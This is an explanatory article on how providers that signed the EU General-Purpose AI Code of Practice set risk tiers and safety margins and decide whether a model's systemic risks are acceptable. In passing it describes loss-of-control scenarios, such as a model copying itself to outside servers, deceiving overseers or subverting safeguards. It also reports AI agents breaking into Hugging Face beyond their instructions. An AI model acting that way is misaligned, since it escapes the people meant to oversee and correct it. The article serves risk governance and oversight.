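# Deciding when systemic risk is acceptable under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

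## What the Code is and where the acceptability decision fits

A company that has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must decide, before it puts a new model on the market, whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It makes this decision using its own criteria. It then explains the decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and it has committed not to go ahead if the risks are unacceptable. The chapter sets no common level of risk at which every company must stop. Martino Lena (2026) observed in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing the rules against definitions "it has little power over".

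The Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider, meaning any company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter (the Code, for short) applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it over nine months, taking comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. The Commission published the result, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, on 10 July 2025.

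### The models and the duties

The Code exists because of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different products. It places some of these in a smaller category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the definitions that accompany the AI Act's *Article 55*, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

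*EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can enter the smaller category. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it can do at least as much as the leading models of the day. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic. (A chip performing a million billion of them every second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25.) The Commission may also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

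The definition of a model with systemic risk shifts as the most advanced models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to use its existing tools to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and look at measures other than compute. The Code's procedure is demanding, and they wrote it with only a handful of companies in mind.

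Article 55(1) places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
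- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

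None of the four duties in Article 55(1) uses the word "acceptable". The Code's drafters cite all of Article 55(1) as the legal basis for the acceptability decision, but the decision fits most naturally under the duty to assess and mitigate risk, because a provider that has to reduce a risk needs some point at which it may stop.

### The four specified risks

A provider has to identify for itself which systemic risks its model carries. The Code (Samwald et al.) also requires every signatory to assess four specific risks, whatever else it finds.

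- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: a model coaches someone with no laboratory training through the production of a pathogen.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it has copied itself to outside servers.
- Cyber offence: a model finds unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid and writes the code to exploit them.
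- Harmful manipulation: a model holds long, personally tailored conversations with millions of voters who do not realise that it is steering them.

The headings overlap in practice. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a cyber-attack, but the agents were also doing something nobody had told them to do. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, described that year's attacks by AI systems on European IT systems as loss-of-control incidents.

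### What signing does in law

Signing is voluntary, and it gives signatories a recognised way to show the Commission that they meet their duties. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods would.

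Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. Such a standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with it gains a presumption of conformity, but only as far as the standard covers the provider's duties. The authorities would then start from the assumption that the provider complies and would have to show otherwise. Article 56, which governs codes of practice, contains no presumption. Some commentators have nevertheless overstated the effect of signing. *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (LexisNexis, 2024) says that codes of practice under the Act bring a "presumption of conformity".

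EU legislators settled the legal status of codes of practice in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The legislators also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the Union, which it had under the old Article 56(6), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the amended *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties, publishes its assessment and keeps monitoring. It can still lay down common rules if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate.

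Article 55(2) still contains the phrase "approved code of practice", although the amendment removed the approval procedure. Recital 41 clarifies that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The Code is a way to demonstrate compliance, but its objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission may still disagree with a signatory that has followed every step.

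### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported a somewhat longer list at the start of August 2025. There is no deadline for signing, so the list can change again.

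The acceptability decision does not concern every signatory of the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Safety and Security chapter is optional for a provider that neither develops a model with systemic risk nor intends to. The chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models that fell under the systemic-risk duties as of mid-2025. All three companies have signed the Code.

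Before the first list of signatories came out, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still described it in January 2026 as the most notable company to decline. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either. None of the four was on the Commission's list in September.

A provider that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it has the same four duties as Google and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. However, a non-signatory has not promised to write acceptance criteria or to hold back a model that fails them. Article 55 may still require it to do something equivalent, depending on how much of the Code one reads into the law.

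### The assessment cycle

The acceptability decision is the third step in a four-step cycle. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald et al.), a signatory completes the full cycle at least once before placing a model on the market.

The company begins by identifying the model's systemic risks. The list already includes cyber offence and the other three risks specified in the Code. The company must also look for further risks, starting from the broad types of harm in the Act's definition and considering examples such as major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power. It keeps those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, would have a significant impact on the EU market and could spread at scale. It then develops scenarios for each risk on the final list. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal group using the model to break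 into hospital networks.

The company then analyses the risk. It gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts, and it tests the model itself. The testers have to draw out the model's full abilities (known as elicitation), because a test with poor tools or clumsy instructions would understate what a determined attacker could get from the model. The company then traces how those abilities could lead to harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a category, such as "moderate" or "critical", or it can be numerical, such as a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros. Two companies can therefore describe much the same danger in terms that are hard for an outsider to compare.

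The company then decides whether the systemic risk is acceptable by comparing what it has learned with the acceptance criteria in its own rulebook. These criteria are usually risk tiers, which are measurable levels of systemic risk defined mainly by what a model can do. The company must leave a safety margin for errors and for changes in the risk. It must judge each risk separately as well as the overall systemic risk.

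If the company does not find the risks acceptable, it adds mitigations and assesses again. Some mitigations change the model's behaviour or limit access to it. For example, the company might train the model to refuse requests for attack code, filter its outputs, or admit only vetted users. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The new round starts from risk identification rather than from the acceptability determination. This makes sense because a safeguard can change how the model behaves, so earlier results may no longer describe it. The company may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still hold.

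The process continues after launch. The company monitors the model in use and runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of additional training. It repeats the full cycle when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for acceptability, for example because a serious incident has occurred or the model has gained access to new tools that extend what it can do. It also repeats the full cycle at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

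The company records this in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework applies across the company. It contains the acceptance criteria and the reasons for them, the safeguards each tier would require, forecasts of when the company's models will pass the highest tier already reached, and the allocation of responsibility for systemic risk. The Safety and Security Model Report, written for a particular model, gives the detailed justification for finding that model's risks acceptable and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also contains the supporting test results, safeguards and any outside evaluations.

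The company must finalise its Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming it. The company can submit the Model Report on the day of the launch. It can submit the full version up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it has sent an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office may therefore not see why the company considers the model's risks acceptable until the model is already on the market.

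## How providers set criteria, tiers and safety margins

Measure 4.1 of the Code sets out the form a provider's acceptance criteria must take and what the provider must explain about them. The provider chooses what level of risk is acceptable.

The Code contains no sample criteria, but METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of advanced models, has written some. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the Code. METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not necessarily reflect its own view of a good framework. The template's tier for cyber offence begins where a model can carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than the cost of hiring human experts. As a concrete test, the model must succeed half the time at hacking exercises that would take a typical human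 expert eight hours.

### The requirements for a tier

A provider must define tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, based on the model's capabilities (what it can do). It may also use propensities (what the model tends to do), estimates of the risk or other suitable metrics. METR's cyber tier uses capability alone. For loss of control, a provider might add a propensity, because a model that can deceive its overseers is more worrying if it has also tried to.

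Capability thresholds are practical because a provider can test a model's capabilities before launch. The probability of harm also depends on who will use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves, and a provider knows much less about either. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. However, a capability is only a proxy for risk. Two models with the same hacking ability pose different risks if anyone can download one but only vetted customers can use the other. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies have typically only compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the actual risk.

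The Code partly closes this gap, because the provider must also consider its estimate of the probability and severity of harm when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But the provider does not have to build that estimate into the tier. If a model falls below the cyber tier but the provider's estimate of the probability of a major attack has doubled since its last model, the Code has no rule for which finding should prevail.

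Tiers must also be measurable. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025) regarded this as the one detail of Measure 4.1 that might change company practice. Campos founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks. He said no company had systematically announced in advance, for all its risks, what test score (70%, for example) would make it stop. Some might have set such scores internally, he added, but he could imagine that others had not.

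The Code does not define "measurable", and METR's template shows how much discretion this leaves providers. A model reaches the template's chemical and biological tier when its guidance makes a non-expert significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Testing this directly would be too dangerous, so METR presumes that a model has reached the tier if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already taken precautions for roughly that level of danger. METR left the tier for harmful manipulation blank, with a note that a developer should define a measurable one.

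The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a provider whose model had passed the top tier would have no tier to compare its next version with. METR points out that a company whose models have already reached the chemical and biological tier needs a second one, and suggests a tier for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. The Code does not specify how far away the next tier may be. If a model scores 48% on a test, a next tier at either 55% or 95% would meet the requirement. However, the Code also says that tiers must be "appropriate", and a provider would struggle to show that the 95% tier is.

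A provider must define capability tiers for the four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, for which METR left the tier blank. It may use other criteria only for risks it has identified itself, and only where tiers do not suit them. For large-scale loss of privacy, for example, the model's general abilities may matter less than how often it reproduces personal data from its training material, so the provider could set a maximum rate.

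Tiers must be measurable, but other criteria only have to be appropriate, so a provider could adopt a general rule instead of a scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example of such a rule from conventional safety work: "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

### Defining, describing and justifying

After defining its tiers, a provider must describe how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also justify why using them this way ensures that the risk is acceptable.

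METR's cyber example defines the tier as a 50% success rate on eight-hour exercises. The description would state that the company may release a model below the tier with its ordinary safeguards, but may release a model at the tier only if it also checks the identity of users who want advanced hacking functions and monitors for criminal use. The justification would have to explain why the tier begins at eight hours rather than four, and why these safeguards are enough.

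METR explains that a model at the tier would be dangerous because it could do work that now takes teams of skilled people, which could make destructive attacks larger and more frequent. A provider relying on the Code would also have to show that the risk is acceptable for a model just below the tier, and for a model at the tier once the safeguards are in place. METR does not make this argument, and it warns that the mitigations it lists may not be sufficient.

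A model just below the tier can still be likely to succeed if it gets several attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at these exercises only 30% of the time. If an attacker can make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A provider that draws the line at 50% for a single attempt should therefore explain why single attempts are the right measure when a model can easily try again. It might answer that failed attacks alert the victim, or that real attacks involve many steps and a failure at any of them sets the attacker back. Either answer would count as a justification under the Code, and the AI Office could check it against evidence.

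The word "ensures" requires a provider to show that its procedure leads to acceptable risk, not just that it followed the procedure. How demanding this is in practice depends on what "acceptable" means.

### No common level of acceptable risk

Samwald and colleagues defined more than thirty terms in the Code's glossary, but not "acceptable". The glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether their models' systemic risks are acceptable. It defines a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk", without specifying the level. A provider can't work out what "acceptable" means from these definitions because they are circular. A risk is acceptable if it meets the criteria that the provider uses to decide whether it is acceptable.

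The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This rules out tiers unrelated to the risk, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

The Code sets no maximum for the probability of catastrophe or the number of deaths, and it does not designate any tier as unacceptable. A provider could define four tiers with stronger safeguards at each and never name a capability that would make it abandon a model. It would still have to justify this approach, but it would not breach the wording of Measure 4.1.

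Earlier drafts of the Code may have pointed towards a firmer line. METR's template for the third draft had a section headed "Known unacceptable risks, how we will detect them, and how we will mitigate them". Its later template still refers in places to an "unacceptable systemic risk tier", a label that does not appear in the final Measure 4.1. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code has less detail on what frameworks should include and puts more weight on general principles. It suggested that the Commission may be hoping for a consensus to emerge from the market.

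CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that under the final text providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but must write down their criteria beforehand. AI Frontiers wrote that companies will have to decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable. This goes a little too far, because a provider may treat the same capability as acceptable with strong safeguards and unacceptable without them.

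The EU, like other regulators, leaves the acceptable level of risk open. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which compares approaches to AI regulation, concludes that no major framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or specified how to verify that a system stays within it.

A provider is not entirely free, however. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They also recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. Campos saw an advantage in the Code's hierarchy, in which each detailed measure serves a broader commitment. A company gains little by meeting a measure on paper if the result does not serve that commitment. This should catch a provider that sets an absurd risk level. It helps much less in choosing between a 0.1% and a 1%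 chance of a catastrophe, which is the kind of choice a serious provider and a serious regulator are more likely to disagree about.

### Setting the criteria in advance

CSET attached great importance to fixing criteria in advance, which in its view ensures that providers cannot adjust their tolerance for risk shortly before a decision to deploy. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* similarly recommends that developers agree on capability thresholds while they are designing an evaluation and do not debate them once it is under way. A company that already knows its model's score and has planned a launch date has an obvious motive to set the threshold just above that score.

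The Code protects against this less firmly than CSET suggested. Under Measure 1.3, a provider updates its Framework "as appropriate". It must record what it changed and why, and the five-day deadline for giving the AI Office access applies again. But the Measure sets no minimum time between a change and a launch. Companies sometimes make late changes. Campos recalled, for example, that Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4.

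A complete ban on late changes would stop providers from promptly tightening criteria that prove too lax. A provider may learn that a test was faulty, or that attackers can do serious damage with a less capable model than it had assumed, and it should then be able to lower the tier at once. The Code could have allowed late changes only where they make the criteria stricter. Instead, it relies on the record of changes, which shows the AI Office that a provider has changed its criteria but may reach the Office only after the launch.

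### Mitigations and forecasts for each tier

Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to include the tiers and, for each one, a high-level description of the safety and security mitigations the provider would need once a model reaches that tier.

METR ties its mitigations to stages of a model's development and use. Before it develops a model at the cyber tier, the imaginary company must protect the weights well enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing them. Before it releases the model, it must also check users' identities, monitor for criminal use, train the model to refuse harmful requests and filter inputs and outputs. For a model that can do much of the work of AI research, METR adds a stage between development and release. Before its own staff use the model, the company must limit what the model can access and log the changes it makes to code, so that the model has few chances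 to sabotage important work unobserved.

Separating the stages is sensible because the dangers begin at different times. Before a model is released, someone can steal it, or it can do damage inside the company. Listing the mitigations in advance also makes it easier to hold the provider to them. If the provider lists identity checks, for example, it is easy to check whether they are in place when a model reaches the tier. But the Code asks only for a high-level description, and a phrase such as "enhanced monitoring" would be much harder to check.

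The provider must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other providers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has blanks for the dates by which the provider thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that one of its models will have exceeded that tier.

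Suppose a company puts those dates at 4, 10 and 24 months from now, and the security upgrade for the next tier takes 8 months. If it starts today, its forecast implies a 10% to 50% chance that the model will arrive before the upgrade is ready. A company that looked only at the middle date would think it had two months to spare. The forecast also matters for the acceptability decision, because a signatory must act when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable.

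Forecasts of this kind can go badly wrong, and the Code requires providers to use their best efforts to keep collecting information that bears on the forecast while a model is on the market. For instance, if users get a model to do things that the provider's testers never managed, the next tier may be closer than the provider thought.

A provider must state in its Framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead and, if so, describe the process. It may answer that they have no influence.

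### The overall risk

A model can pass on every separate risk and still fail on overall risk, because several small risks may add up to a large one. Suppose a provider estimates that each of the four specified risks has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A provider that accepts 1% for each risk has to decide whether it also accepts 3.9% for the model. To keep the overall chance down to 1%, it would have to hold each risk to about 0.25%.

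The four risks are unlikely to be fully independent. One method of getting round a model's refusals might unlock help with both biological weapons and cyber-attacks. In the extreme case, where all four catastrophes have one common cause and always happen together, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 3.9% to 1%, but the chance of two or more in the same year rises from about 0.06% to 1%. A provider that reports only the chance of at least one catastrophe would therefore make the more dangerous situation look safer.

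The Code prescribes no method for combining risks. It also allows providers to express their estimates in words, which makes the task harder because there is no obvious way to add up four "moderate" risks. A provider could adopt a rule, for example that three moderate risks make a high overall risk. It could also declare the overall risk acceptable whenever each separate risk is acceptable. This second rule would be simple, but it would ignore how risks accumulate, so the provider would find it hard to justify as a way of ensuring that the overall risk is acceptable.

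METR notes that the Code requires some process for judging the overall risk, and METR lists three possible starting points. A provider could set a limit for a particular outcome, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It could draw up a list of severe outcomes to avoid. Or it could multiply the likelihood of each harm by its impact.

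Organising the assessment by outcome helps a provider count every route to the same harm. For example, a criminal using the model and a model acting outside human control could both bring down a power grid. But the provider then has to compare a failed power grid with a manipulated election. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives an expected harm for each risk, which the provider can add up if it measures all harms in the same unit. This method treats a 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths as equally bad, since both come to 10 expected deaths. Many people would consider the second worse, and the Code is mainly about risks of that kind.

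Risk management and safety engineering have a well-established literature, but Ziosi and colleagues report that the use of these approaches on the most advanced AI is still comparatively limited. Marta Ziosi was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code.

### The safety margin

A provider that simply compared a test score with a tier would be assuming that the score was right and would stay right. The Code therefore requires a safety margin, which must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

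- **The sources of the risk.** A model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because someone has connected it to better tools.
- **The assessment.** The testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
- **The mitigations.** People may get round a safeguard or switch it off, or the model itself may subvert it.

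The margin covers the error that remains after the tests meet their own requirements. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the provider's risk scenarios, and must give the model tools like those it will have in use. Past results are probably the best guide to the margin's size. If outside researchers repeatedly got scores 10 points higher from a provider's earlier models than its own testers did, the provider has good reason to allow 10 points for the next one. The provider must also consider the extra uncertainty if it looked for qualified outside evaluators and could not appoint any.

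Providers need a separate margin for safeguards, which may work less well in use than in testing. The more a provider's decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including against people trying to defeat it. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests in testing, so that 50 out of 1,000 get through. If the provider assumes that attackers will learn to evade the filter and that it will stop only 80%, 200 get through, which is four times as many.

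*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that some thresholds disregard safeguards, because people can get round virtually all of them. It also recommends building the margin into the threshold by setting it at "substantial" harm, which is below "severe" harm. Under the Code, providers add a margin when they apply their criteria, and they can count safeguards they have tested. A provider could both set a cautious tier and add a margin when applying it. It would need to say so, since an outsider who saw only a small margin could not tell whether the provider had been careless or had already been cautious in setting the tier.

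A provider must also leave a margin when it claims that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The Code reduces some duties for such a model, including outside evaluation. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The margin must be wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything the provider does not know about the older model.

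### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a provider's cyber tier begins at a score of 60% on a test, and its new model scores 48%. The provider allows 8 points for weak elicitation, 5 points for improvement after the test and 3 points for measurement error. It leaves safeguards out of the calculation at this stage because it is only deciding whether the model has reached the tier.

If the provider adds up the allowances, it gets 16 points and an adjusted score of 64%. The tier counts as reached. If it combines them as a root sum of squares, it squares each allowance, adds the squares and takes the square root:

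√(8² + 5² + 3²) = √98 ≈ 9.9

The adjusted score is then about 58%, and the tier does not count as reached. The model, the test and the three allowances are the same in both cases.

The root sum of squares suits independent errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Such errors partly cancel out, so simply adding them up would exaggerate the total uncertainty. Measurement error is often of this kind. For example, if a test has only a few dozen tasks, a model's score may be a little too high or too low by chance.

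Simple addition suits errors that push in the same direction and can easily occur together. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and almost never more capable. Improvement after the test nearly always increases the model's capabilities. These two errors do not cancel out, so the root sum of squares is too lenient for most of the margin in this example.

A more careful provider could combine the methods by dividing each allowance into the error it expects and its uncertainty about that error. The 8 points for elicitation might consist of an expected shortfall of 5 and an uncertainty of 3, and the 5 points for later improvement might be an expected gain of 3 and an uncertainty of 2. The 3 points for measurement error would all be uncertainty, since the provider expects no shift in either direction. The provider adds the expected shifts to get 8 points. Assuming the uncertainties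 are independent, it combines them as a root sum of squares, √(3² + 2² + 3²), or about 4.7 points. The adjusted score is then 60.7%, just over the threshold.

| Method | Total allowance (points) | Adjusted score | Tier reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all the allowances | 16 | 64% | Yes |
| Root sum of squares | 9.9 | 57.9% | No |
| Add expected shifts, combine uncertainties | 12.7 | 60.7% | Yes |

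The Code lets the provider choose both the size of the allowances and the method of combining them. The choice of method can also leave other duties with almost no effect. Suppose the provider could not find an outside evaluator and allows 2 more points for the extra uncertainty. Simple addition raises the adjusted score by 2 points, to 66%, while the root sum of squares raises it by only about 0.2 points. With the root sum of squares, the provider would have to allow almost 7 points for the missing evaluator before the tier counted as reached.

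The provider must give details of its margins in the Model Report. If it includes the individual allowances and the method, rather than a general assurance, the AI Office can redo the calculation and ask why the provider chose that method. METR's sample wording on margins closely follows the Code's three areas but contains no figures, so a provider that copied it would still have to work out its own margins.

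A model can reach a tier and still pose an acceptable risk. In this example, the provider would have to put in place the safeguards it has listed for the cyber tier, allow for the chance that they fail, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider has committed not to go ahead if that risk is unacceptable.

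## Proceeding, restricting or stopping

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues worded the rule so that a signatory that cannot decide whether a risk is acceptable must not go ahead, just as if it had found the risk unacceptable.

The decision to proceed can differ between development, marketing and use. "Use" includes the provider's own use, so a company might let fifty of its engineers work with a model that it considers too dangerous to sell. It might also sell a finished model but decide against training it further, because the model would then reach a risk tier for which the company has no safeguards ready.

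### Responses to an unacceptable risk

A provider must act if it has not found the risks acceptable, or if it can reasonably foresee that it soon won't. It must make sure that the risks are acceptable, and will stay so, before it proceeds. The Code lists three responses:

- keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it, "as necessary";
- adding safety or security mitigations;
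- repeating the risk identification, the analysis and the acceptance determination.

A provider must do everything on the list, so adding a filter doesn't excuse it from the new assessment. But the market measures in the first item apply only "as necessary", so the provider can choose among them. For example, a provider that learns criminals are using one of its models to write ransomware could tighten the licence, limit the hacking functions to vetted customers, stop accepting new customers or shut the model down for everyone. The Code does not rank these options, and the provider only has to do enough to make the risk acceptable by its own criteria.

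Some of the options exist only for certain models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within minutes, whereas one that has published the weights can stop distributing them but cannot get back the copies others have downloaded. Its control over the risk from such a model therefore depends almost entirely on what it decides before release.

Halting training is not on the list. It follows from the opening rule, under which a signatory may continue development only if the risks are acceptable. A provider that read only the list might hold back the release and carry on training, which would be a mistake if the danger lay in the training itself, for instance because the model could copy itself out of the company's data centre. (Whether the AI Act covers development before marketing at all is disputed.)

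The duty to act on foreseeable risks depends on the word "soon", which the Code does not define. A sensible way to interpret it would be to compare when the provider expects the risk to become unacceptable with how long it needs to build the next safeguards. If the safeguards will not be ready in time, the provider must act now, even though the risk is acceptable today.

### Deciding to continue training

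A provider must complete the full assessment before it places a model on the market. By then it may have been training the model for months. During training, the Code requires only lighter tests at trigger points the provider has chosen. These tests can be automated, and they do not have to meet the standards for a full evaluation, such as strong elicitation, qualified testers and independent outside evaluators. For a full evaluation, the Code suggests usually giving testers at least 20 business days.

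It is therefore unclear what a provider should base a decision to continue training on. The more plausible reading is that it makes a provisional acceptance determination from the evidence it has at the time: the lighter tests, the full assessment of an earlier model and its forecast of what further training will add. A strict reading would require a complete determination at every stage, because Measure 4.2 applies to development as well as marketing, but the lighter tests would then have little purpose. Since a provisional determination is based on weaker evidence, its safety margin should be wider. Measure 1.2 also requires the provider to deepen its assessment, if necessary to a full one, when the lighter tests or an incident give it reason to.

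Before pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the provider has no new model to test, so it can rely only on forecasts and its experience with earlier models.

The further apart the trigger points are, the larger the safety margin a provider needs. Suppose a provider's cyber tier begins at a score of 60%, its model gains 3 points a week during training, and the provider tests it every eight weeks. A model that scores 40% on one test could reach 64% by the next, more than a week after entering the tier. To be sure of stopping in time, the provider would have to treat any score of 36% or more as reaching the tier, before allowing for any other errors. If it tested every two weeks, it could raise that threshold to 54%.

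The provider must describe and justify its trigger points in its Framework, so the AI Office can ask about their spacing, possibly while the model is still being trained. The AI Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the conditions for systemic risk, and the provider must confirm the Framework within four weeks of that notification. The Model Report, which contains the evidence about the particular model, comes later.

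### Justifying the decision to the AI Office

Under Measure 7.2, the provider must use the Model Report to justify its finding that the risks are acceptable, give details of the safety margins and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a model that relies on a filter to block requests for attack code, one such condition might be that someone publishes a reliable way round the filter.

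The provider must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, which gives it a motive to list only a few, in vague terms. However, it must list every condition it can reasonably foresee. If the filter is the main safeguard and the report does not consider what happens when the filter fails, the AI Office has an obvious reason to object.

The provider must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether governments or other outsiders informed the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators' findings informed it. It must provide any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, so the AI Office may be able to see whether the provider went ahead despite a warning.

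The rest of the Model Report should help the AI Office check the reasoning. The provider must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. A large difference would mean the decision depends heavily on the safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the provider must also supply at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and more if the AI Office asks.

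A provider must write a Model Report for a model it plans to put on the market, but not for one it shelves. It must still keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and give the AI Office evidence of them on request, but the Office would need to know that there was something to ask about. The Office will therefore tend to see the cases in which a provider found the risk acceptable, though the cases in which it found the risk too high would show more about how much risk the provider is willing to accept.

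### Reopening the decision

After launch, the provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the systemic risk has been materially undermined. The update requires a full assessment, including a new acceptance determination, so the provider must decide again whether to proceed.

A provider may have grounds to reopen its decision even if its model has not changed since launch. These include near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and incidents involving a "similar model", which may belong to another company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, other providers with comparable models may have had to ask whether their own justifications still held. A better testing method can also be grounds for reopening the decision.

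If the provider itself changes the model, for example by giving it new tools, it must finish the assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. In other cases, it should finish both within "a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

The Code does not explicitly require a provider to suspend the model while it works on an update. A provider might argue that its original finding remains valid until it makes a new one. This argument is weak when the justification for that finding no longer holds, and Measure 4.2 requires action even when a risk is only about to become unacceptable. But a provider that thinks it can fix the justification could keep selling the model for some time.

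### The shorter route for similar models

The process is shorter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The provider does not need outside evaluators for the assessment or for monitoring after launch, and it does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the new model qualifies on every identified risk, the provider is also exempt from the six-monthly updates. The provider compares the models risk by risk, so the shorter process may apply to harmful manipulation while the full process applies to cyber offence.

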